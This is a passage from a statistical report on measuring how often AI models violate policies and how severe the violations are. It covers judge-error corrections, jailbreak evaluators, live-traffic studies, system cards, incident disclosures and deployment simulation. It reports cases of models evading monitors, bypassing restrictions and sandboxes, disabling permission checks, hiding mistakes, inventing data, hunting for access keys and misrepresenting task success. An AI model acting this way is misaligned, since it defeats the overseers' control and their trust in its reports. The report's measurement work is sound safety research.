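The correction subtracts one small number from another, so a small error in f can make the result badly wrong. Suppose people check 1,000 clean responses to estimate a false-positive rate that is really 0.1%. They have a 37% chance of finding no false flags, which makes the corrected rate 0.21%, about double the true rate. They have a 26% chance of finding two or more, which makes the corrected rate negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the specificity (1 − f) for a film catalogue from only three labels, and three of the catalogue's four corrected rates were negative.

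The severe levels have the same problem. If people graded only 20 truly high responses, the 60% in the table would have a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, and the corrected number of high violations could be from about 74 to 156. The rate in the "truly none, graded high" cell is even harder to estimate. If the judge graded none of 10,000 clean responses high, there could still be 300 false high grades per million, three times the true number of high violations.

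Inversion also fails if the judge gives two levels almost the same pattern of grades, because the matrix then barely distinguishes them. AI judges may do this at the ends of a scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), which had models score clinical drawings from 0 to 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to only 3 of the 100 drawings that deserved it. GPT-5 gave it to 22 of them, and to 52 when shown some examples, but its scores still leaned towards the middle.

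If the judge never assigns one of the severity levels, its confusion matrix has no inverse. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a classifier that assigned every AI security incident to a specific category, although about 38% of the human-labelled incidents belonged to none of them. The paper's correction for missed cases could not recover this group because the classifier never predicted it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report a more extreme case, in which an automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 test conversations with a food-ordering agent, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags and an estimated recall of zero, the Rogan–Gladen correction cannot estimate the true defect rate.

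Lee and colleagues suggest either merging rare levels or using a banded matrix, which allows errors only between neighbouring levels. Merging would lose the separate count of high violations here. *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025) offers some support for banding, since most of the models' errors there were between adjacent levels. For violation reports, though, a banded matrix could not represent the two errors that most affect the high-severity count: grading a clean response as high and missing a high violation.

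Lee and colleagues tested the full-matrix correction on simulated grades for 1,000 papers, using 200 human-graded items and a judge that favoured the middle of a six-level scale. The correction clearly improved the estimates in the middle of the scale. At the "strong accept" end, where the true number was 50, the average estimate was 43 before correction and 57 after, so it was off by 7 both times.

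### Putting the judge's errors into the interval

An interval that treats r and f as known is too narrow. When r and f come from separate labelled samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(p_obs) + p² Var(r) + (1 − p)² Var(f)] / (r − f)².

If people have checked the example judge's verdicts on 100 true violations and 10,000 clean responses, the 95% interval for the corrected rate is about 0.03% to 0.17%. Uncertainty about f accounts for 97% of the variance, so having the judge read more traffic would hardly narrow the interval. To keep the margin of error from f alone within 20% of the true rate, people would have to check about 120,000 clean responses. Pinterest therefore sizes its validation samples mainly by the number of clean items. It applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or when judge bias could be mistaken for a real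 trend.

The bootstrap can handle more complicated designs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments. In each of 10,000 rounds, it redrew the papers at random, drew new values of the classifier's recall and specificity from their binomial distributions, and applied the correction. The classifier's specificity was 96.8%, so any observed rate below 3.2% became a corrected rate of zero. That is tolerable for a common event, but it makes the correction useless for most violations, which are rare. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian tendencies in language models, also resampled the human-labelled data along with the test results. For severity, the analyst can redraw the human-graded responses, rebuild the matrix and invert it in each round. If many rounds give negative counts, the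 matrix is too poorly estimated to use.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates and estimates the judge's average mistake directly. People label a random subsample, and the analyst adds the average difference between the human and AI labels to the judge's overall rate:

p̂ = (judge's rate in all the traffic) + (human rate − judge's rate, in the subsample).

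A later version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

p̂ = (human rate in the subsample) + λ × (judge's rate in all the traffic − judge's rate in the subsample).

With λ at 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ at 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. The analyst chooses λ to minimise the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ makes the most efficient use of yes-or-no labels.

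Their formulas give these results for the example, with a million judged responses and 10,000 human labels. The last row is for a different design, in which people check every flagged response and use the remaining labels on unflagged ones.

| Method | Standard error, when the true rate is 0.100% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.032 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.037 points |
| PPI | 0.033 points |
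| PPI++ (λ = 0.47) | 0.024 points |
| Checking all 1,899 flags and 8,101 unflagged responses | 0.012 points |

Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are both worse here than ignoring the judge, because false flags add more noise than the judge's labels on the extra outputs remove. PPI++ helps because it counts each flag as about half a violation, which is close to the share of flags that are true. Checking the flagged outputs works best. There is a 44% chance that the unflagged part of that sample would contain no missed violations. The estimate would then be only about 10% too low, because the judge catches 90% of violations.

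PPI also works for severity scores. The analyst replaces the yes-or-no labels with scores, counting clean responses as zero, to estimate the expected severity per response. Dividing this by the corrected rate gives the mean severity of a violation. Chen and colleagues show that with more than two possible values, the best estimator uses the average true score for each judge grade. In the confusion matrix above, responses graded low have an average true severity of 0.40, because most of these flags are false. The average is 2.02 for medium and 2.91 for high. Regrading all 356 responses that the judge marked medium or high would find 95 of the 100 high-severity violations.

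The drawback of PPI is that the human-labelled sample must represent the traffic. Suppose a developer calibrates the judge on a test set in which half the responses are violations. The judge's rate in that set is 4.95 points below the human rate, so PPI without weights would estimate the traffic rate at 5.1% instead of 0.1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 0.1% if the judge had the same recall and false-positive rate on the test set and the traffic. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. This is a strong assumption, because the clean responses in a hand-picked test set are often near misses, which are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. A developer who draws the labelled sample from the traffic with known probabilities does not have to choose between the two assumptions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most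 work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling plan, though newer versions allow earlier results to influence which items people label.

Comparing two models is riskier than estimating one rate, because the judge may make different errors on each model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested calibrating a judge on one model and reusing the correction for another. On biology questions, one judge's r − f, known as Youden's J, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison, reusing the calibration gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, but comparing J is too coarse a check when violations are rare. If f rose from 0.10% to 0.15% with a new model, J would fall only from 0.899 to 0.8985, yet the old correction would show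 a 56% rise in violations when the true rate had not changed.

### Eight evaluators, one set of responses

Differences between judges can also come from different ideas of what counts as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, attacked two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 harmful requests each. They then applied eight evaluators from published papers to the same 1,040 responses. One of the researchers labelled every response under a written rule and found 48 successful attacks. The counts below combine both models:

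| Evaluator | Successes reported | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 50 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 65 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 9 | 8 |

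On the same 520 Llama 3 responses, the HarmBench classifier gave a success rate of 1.9% and OpenAI Moderation gave 7.7%, the lowest and highest rates for any single model. The two evaluators disagreed about which model was safer, while the human labels showed little difference (4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3). The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 harmless Llama 3 responses. Nearly all of these were refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons.

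A judge can get the total right while misclassifying many individual responses. On the 1–5 scale, GPT-4o labeled 48 responses as successes, which was the correct total, but a third of them were false and it missed an equal number of real ones. Severity figures based on those 48 would include the false successes and omit the missed ones.

That judge's result also depended heavily on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some published papers do, gave 1.3%. The 0–10 judge's rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at different cutoffs because most of its scores were near 0 or 10. Raising the cutoff on the five-point scale between two reports could therefore lower the rate by about 70% even if the responses were the same, which is the same effect as loosening the policy.

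### Recall that changes with severity

Blatant violations should be easier to spot, so recall may rise with severity. In the confusion matrix above, the judge catches 85% of low violations, 97% of medium ones and 99% of high ones. Even without false flags or grading errors, the violations it caught would have a mean severity of 1.54 instead of 1.50. A single recall figure would also become inaccurate if the mix of violations changed. The study by Wan and colleagues fits this pattern because many of the missed successes were responses to misinformation requests, which their rule treats as less severe than requests about weapons or hacking.

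The food-ordering agent is a counterexample. In another batch of conversations, human reviewers confirmed 85 problems, mostly high-severity ones such as errors with money or order confirmation, and the automatic check again failed to report recurring defects. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to problems that are visible only across several turns. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge could see the danger only by comparing that message with what was already in the cart. The AI judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations, but its scoring form had no category for most of the defects it noted, and the pass/fail check ignored its scores. This was a small study of one company's product, but it shows that a developer can't assume its system catches severe violations and has to estimate recall separately at each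 severity level.

### When human graders disagree

Every correction so far has treated the human label as the truth. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled the same 1,050 responses. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, while the AI judge marked 163. The two people gave 93% of the responses the same label, but that label was usually "harmless". Their totals imply that both marked only 93 responses as harmful.

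The judge's error rates on the responses that people checked can't be used to correct its rate for the full collection, because the checked responses were not typical. The judge flagged 15.5% of them, compared with 3.7% of the full collection of 41,944 responses. Its apparent false-positive rate on the checked responses is 2.8% by the first person's labels and 7.3% by the second's. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 3.7% figure gives 1.0% with the first person's labels and a negative rate with the second's, and neither result is credible.

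A judge can also have high recall but poor agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, an AI judge caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the responses that human annotators considered harmful. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.33 to 0.39.

Having several people label each response reduces careless mistakes. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers matched policy experts' labels better than a single reviewer did, scoring about three percentage points higher on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that are flagged). Voting doesn't settle a disagreement about what the policy means. In that case, the developer can calculate the rate and severity under each person's labels and report the range, or clarify the policy and have people label the sample again.

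### Changes of judge or policy

Changing the judge can create an apparent trend even if the model's outputs stay the same. If the new judge's false-positive rate were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, with everything else in the first example unchanged, the observed rate would fall from 0.19% to 0.14% and the observed mean severity would rise from 1.24 to 1.32. A reader might wrongly credit the developer with preventing mild violations. Such differences between judges are realistic. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, recall varied by 18 percentage points across the AI models that Dobi and colleagues tested.

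A developer that changes its judge can measure the effect by keeping a sample of old responses and having both judges grade it. If the difference is large, the new judge can regrade the earlier samples so that the whole series follows one standard. A change of policy also requires new human labels, because the existing ones follow the old policy. Pinterest records the version of the policy, instructions and model used for each label, and keeps the model version fixed where it can. When its measured rate jumps, it relabels the same items and has experts review the flags that most affect the rate before accepting the change as real.

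## What has been measured in live use, and what incident reports add

Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, carried out one of the most detailed studies of severity in live traffic. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, between 12 and 19 December 2025, and looked for those that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions.

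### Severity levels in the Claude conversations

Each kind of distortion had four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. On the scale for beliefs, Claude might fail to correct a mistaken statistic (mild), validate a questionable belief (moderate), or confirm a delusion or invent information (severe). On the scale for actions, the user might ask whether to send a message now (mild), regularly ask what to do about significant decisions (moderate), or hand over many decisions in several areas of life (severe).

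The screening model, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed on 110,233 conversations, about 7%, for Claude Opus 4.5 to grade. Opus found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's web page on the study also gives approximate rates for the lower levels, which are enough to calculate conditional severity:

| Potential to distort | Mild, per 100,000 conversations | Moderate | Severe | Any level | Severe share of all cases |
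|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1,670 | 410 | 76 | 2,150 | 3.5% |
| Value judgments | 1,430 | 480 | 48 | 1,950 | 2.4% |
| Actions | 2,130 | 880 | 17 | 3,030 | 0.6% |

Distortion of actions was the most common of the three kinds and the least likely to be severe. Ranking the kinds by their severe rate instead of their overall rate would move it from first to last.

The ranking by average severity again depends on the scores assigned to the severity levels. If the levels score 1, 2 and 3, the mean severity is 1.26 for beliefs, 1.29 for value judgments and 1.30 for actions. If a severe case scores 10 instead of 3, the means are 1.51, 1.46 and 1.34, which reverses the ranking.

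Developers also can't reliably estimate the rate of severe cases by extrapolating from milder ones. For actions, mild cases were about 2.4 times as common as moderate ones. If the rate fell by the same factor from moderate to severe, there would be about 370 severe cases per 100,000 conversations, about 22 times the rate obtained using Opus. For beliefs, the same method would predict 100 per 100,000, much closer to the reported 76.

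These figures measure potential for harm, not the rate of rule violations. The grades for value judgments and actions depend partly on what the user does, such as relying on Claude for every moral question. The sample also mixed eight Claude models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling about 62% of conversations, so the rates don't describe any single model.

### Topics, vulnerable users and signs of harm

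The rate varied widely by topic, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of topics. In the paper, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of usage. The chart on Anthropic's web page shows somewhat higher rates for the three personal topics, including about 9.5% for relationships.

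Neither the paper nor the web page splits moderate from severe potential by topic, but both report how often users seemed to have acted on a distorted belief or sent a message they later regretted, which Sharma and colleagues call actualized distortion. The web page puts the rate at about 0.65% of conversations on society and culture and 0.57% of those on relationships. Dividing these figures by each topic's rate of moderate or severe potential gives about 10% for society and culture and 6% for relationships. So relationships had the highest rate of potential distortion, but a smaller share of those conversations showed signs of consequences than for society and culture.

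Opus also graded four risk factors, including how vulnerable the user seemed and how attached they were to Claude. When risk factors were more severe, the rate of moderate or severe potential was mostly higher, as was the share of those conversations that showed signs of actual distortion. Here, rate and one measure of severity rose together. But Opus graded both the risk factors and the distortion from the same transcript, so it may have given alarming conversations high grades on everything.

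Across all topics, Opus flagged signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and their actions in 0.018%. These are about 10% and 2%, respectively, of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues consider the rates lower bounds, since a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. They had only a handful of positive examples for checking these classifiers.

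### How reliable the severe rate is

Sampling error contributes little to the uncertainty. The 0.076% rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, so its 95% margin of error is about 6% of that rate. Grading errors could be much larger.

To check the grades, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 grades exactly and came within one level on 96%. Agreement within one level is weak evidence that the severe rate is accurate, because confusing moderate with severe still counts as agreement. If Opus mistook one in ten moderate distortions of belief for severe ones, it would add about 40 false severe cases per 100,000 conversations, more than half the reported 76, and agreement within one level could still be perfect. It could also be perfect for a judge that never used the top level.

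We also can't estimate the missing error rates from the 50 conversations, because these came from chats that users had chosen to rate, and Sharma and colleagues included extra ones that a classifier had predicted to be severe. Even if all 50 had been ordinary, harmless conversations and Opus had graded none of them severe, its false-positive rate could still have been as high as 6%, about 80 times the reported severe rate.

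The screen introduces smaller errors. It missed about a tenth of moderate and severe cases and a larger share of mild ones, so the table above probably makes the average case look slightly too severe. These miss rates come from a test on 5,000 rated conversations, of which the screen removed 78%. It removed 93% of the main sample, so its miss rates in ordinary traffic could differ. The screen also excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study does not measure misuse such as planning an attack.

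Sharma and colleagues found that, among chats that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or users' choice of which chats to rate had changed. Complaints would be a poor substitute for sampling, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and those who had apparently acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

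### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

The figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 mostly concern what users write. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into numbers of people. Of about 800 million weekly users, 0.07%, or about 560,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15%, or 1.2 million, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. These numbers indicate how many people a bad response could reach, but they don't measure how many received one.

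OpenAI reported the model's own failures in live traffic only as relative changes. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, by 65% for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If messages with suicidal indicators make up 0.05% of traffic, the model would respond poorly to 17.5 of them per million messages of all traffic in the first case and 1.75 per million in the second.

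The published reductions in failure rates don't show whether severity changed. A response counted as a failure if it did "not fully comply" with the guidelines, which could mean leaving out a helpline number or encouraging a delusion. An update that mainly fixed small omissions would lower the failure rate but raise the average severity of the remaining failures.

OpenAI's difficult test conversations gave different relative improvements from live use:

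| Subject | Failures in tests, before and after the update | Relative cut in tests | Estimated cut in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For two of the three subjects, the test improvements overstate the improvement in live traffic. The live estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change the results because such conversations are so rare, and that it accepts some false alarms from its detection system in order to find enough real cases. Clinicians who judged whether responses were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

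According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model gave safer answers than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some taken from live use and some from adversarial testers, and this was also true in high-severity scenarios. Like the test conversations above, these requests are hard cases, so the comparison doesn't show how often either model responds unsafely in ordinary use.

### What recent system cards report

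Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports rates from monitoring the company's internal use. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model), Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to finish a user's task. In fewer than 0.001%, it tried to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. The card describes several of these cases, including some that another safeguard blocked, but doesn't give counts by severity.

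The denominator combines employees' real work with transcripts from tests. If half the completions came from tests, the rate in either setting could be anywhere from zero to twice the published rate, depending on where the misbehaviour happened. Neither rate would necessarily apply to customers, who use the model for other things.

A completion is also a small unit for an agent, which may produce hundreds of them in a single task. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of evading monitors and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Both rates are at least 200 times Anthropic's figure, which is per completion. The difference in units alone could produce a 200-fold gap, because 2% of sessions is the same as 0.01% of completions if each session has 200 completions and each bad session contains one bad completion. The two sources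 also differ in their models, definitions and judges, so comparing them can't show which agents behave better.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports about 55% fewer safeguard blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's products. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. A block means that a filter stopped a request, rightly or wrongly. Blocks can fall because the filter raises fewer false alarms, users make fewer risky requests, or the filter misses more of those requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would suggest fewer false alarms, but the number of blocks alone can't confirm this.

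OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports higher-severity flags separately, but it compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol in relative terms, using simulated tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI also published counts by severity tier for the coding agents its own staff use. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a predecessor of its current Gemini 4, gave changes in automated safety test results relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro, not rates from live use.

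### Incidents without a denominator

Developers also publish reports of individual incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases that OpenAI released on 16 September, in which its models hid mistakes, invented data, searched for other people's access keys and uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026).

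Dividing the number of these cases by traffic wouldn't give a valid rate for deployed models, because some happened during training or involved an unreleased model. The cases also differ in how many events they cover. One of the six covers 27 summaries in which a model had left itself instructions to ignore its developer, while another covers two uploads several months apart.

Mother Jones, citing Axios, gives a much larger number. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most were not public, and Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm from them. The companies had deliberately created conditions for such behaviour in internal safety tests. A total of 30,000 incidents would be a rate of 0.1% in 30 million agent runs but 0.001% in 3 billion. The total could also grow because the companies ran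 more tests or searched old logs more thoroughly.

An incident can still prove that a failure is possible, though a single incident is little evidence of how often the failure would happen again. It also sets a minimum for the number of failures and for how severe they can get, which a traffic sample may be too small to establish. The most severe case of this kind that OpenAI has described involved models under evaluation that gained internet access and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.

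Incidents also show developers what to look for. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 found that in one of thousands of trials, the model had used a flaw in its closed test environment to read files outside that environment. The partner then searched earlier records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught this and other recent cases. This is useful evidence about the recall of Anthropic's internal evaluations, but not enough to estimate it.

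The severity grades in incident reports usually come from the developer. Anthropic rated the Fable 5.1 case as low severity because the model hid nothing, changed nothing outside the test and used no hacking techniques. It also noted that the same flaw could in theory have let the model run any code it chose. The case would therefore get a lower grade on a scale based on what happened than on one based on what could have happened. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, but judged that these interactions were not breaches.

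### Why published incidents are worse than average

Severe violations are more likely to be noticed, investigated and published. If θⱼ is the share of violations at severity j, and dⱼ is the chance that a violation at that level becomes public, then

share of published incidents at level j = θⱼdⱼ / Σ θₖdₖ.

Take the earlier example of 150 low, 40 medium and 10 high violations. Suppose a developer publishes 1% of the low ones, 10% of the medium ones and 80% of the high ones. It then adopts a more open policy and publishes 10%, 40% and 90%. The expected numbers are:

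| | Low | Medium | High | Total | High share | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All violations | 150 | 40 | 10 | 200 | 5% | 1.30 |
| Published, selective policy | 1.5 | 4 | 8 | 13.5 | 59% | 2.48 |
| Published, open policy | 15 | 16 | 9 | 40 | 23% | 1.85 |

Under the selective policy, high-severity cases are nearly 12 times as common among published incidents as among all violations. After the policy changes, the number of published incidents triples and their average severity falls. A reader might think the model was failing more often but less severely, even though its behavior has not changed.

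OpenAI made a change of this kind in September 2026. Any employee can now flag a suspected case, and OpenAI favours disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain. Counts from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, and the newer list should contain a larger share of minor cases.

The procedure also delays some kinds of case more than others. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details further. If these slower cases tend to be more severe, the most recent part of the list will look too mild until they are published.

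Some cases may stay unpublished for reasons unrelated to severity. Before publishing the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic had another Claude model review the alignment chapter. According to the review, staff had grouped the file-reading incident with two other observations that the chapter covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's permission to describe those two and considered them less concerning.

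A developer with two separate sources of incident reports can estimate the total number of incidents, including those missing from both. Suppose automated monitoring finds 100 incidents, employees report 60, and 20 are on both lists. Monitoring has then caught a third of the incidents that employees reported. If the two sources are independent, it has also caught about a third of all incidents, so the total is about 100 × 60 / 20 = 300. The sources are rarely independent, because a dramatic incident is more likely to appear in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Making a separate estimate for each severity level reduces this problem if each level has enough cases.

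### Which incidents developers must report

Laws that require companies to report incidents cover only those above a certain severity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same term. In the EU, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving their most advanced models, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies that sign it can comply.

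| Rule | Incidents that developers must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the model); harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
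| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, with a definition close to California's | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights; deaths; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms |

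California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Most violations in this report's examples would fall far below it, as would nearly all the severe conversations in the Claude study. Under the EU code, one death or one serious injury can be enough to make an event reportable, so the same event may qualify in Europe but not in California.

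Fried and Sabin's account of OpenAI's six cases mentions no deaths or injuries. Those cases would be reportable in California only if a model's deception had materially raised catastrophic risk, and whether it had is a matter of judgement. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing voluntarily because the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

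Most of these duties depend on whether harm has occurred, not on what a response contains, so a developer might have to report only one of two identical responses if only one led to harm. Developers can also report only the incidents they detect, so one with weak monitoring may report fewer than a competitor whose models behave better.

If developers detected and reported every incident above a legal threshold, and also published their amount of traffic, readers could calculate an exceedance rate. The uncertainty would still be large. Two reportable incidents in a year are consistent with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 a year, and a year with none is consistent with an average of up to 3.

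## Estimates made before a model is released

Samples of live traffic and incident reports come from models that people are already using. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate beforehand, and tests built from hard prompts can't supply one on their own. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays real conversations using the unreleased model.

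### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, then count. The share of responses with a violation is the forecast.
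5. After the release, grade real responses from the new model in the same way and compare the two rates.

Deployment simulation estimates the traffic rate, p = Σ w(x)q(x), by taking each prompt's share of traffic, w(x), from the old model and the chance that the prompt leads to a violation, q(x), from the new model. The forecast will therefore be wrong if users start asking for different things or if the new model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product.

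Real prompts also give the model few clues that it is being tested. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. It classified about 99% or more of the material from each group of conventional tests as tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study, 11 are forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine mostly involve dishonesty or shirking, such as inventing facts. Williams and colleagues simulated the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 using their 1.3 million conversations. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

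| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged so widely, from 2 to 322 per 100,000, that any forecast with a high rate for invented facts and a low rate for extremism will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 with either method.

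The simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. For most kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made from real prompts that had drawn bad responses. In 13 cases, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the test's six misses concerned extremism, where its failure rate was zero for every model and so could not show a change. With the smaller changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

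Assuming that nothing would change was a harder rival to beat. Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with a score based on the likelihood. If N responses contain K violations, a forecast p scores

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p-value 0.66). Its error factor was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a no-change forecast is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows before the release which ones they will be.

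This score gives most weight to common violations, whatever their severity. The simulation's poor forecast for invented facts counted against it 73 times as heavily as its better forecast for extremism counted in its favour. A large error about a rare, grave violation would barely affect the average.

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. They had not yet looked at the outcomes when they made the revisions, but the model was already out. The original forecasts did not beat either the no-change assumption or Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin. The revised forecasts at first clearly beat Challenging Prompts, but the margin became borderline after the researchers corrected an error that had made the test-based estimates look worse.

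### Where the errors came from

The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 was 21 times too low, while using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have given a figure about three times too low. To trace such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that what users asked was the same. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

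After release, a single model's rate of harmful outputs often varied more from week to week than it differed from the next model's rate, though updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this.

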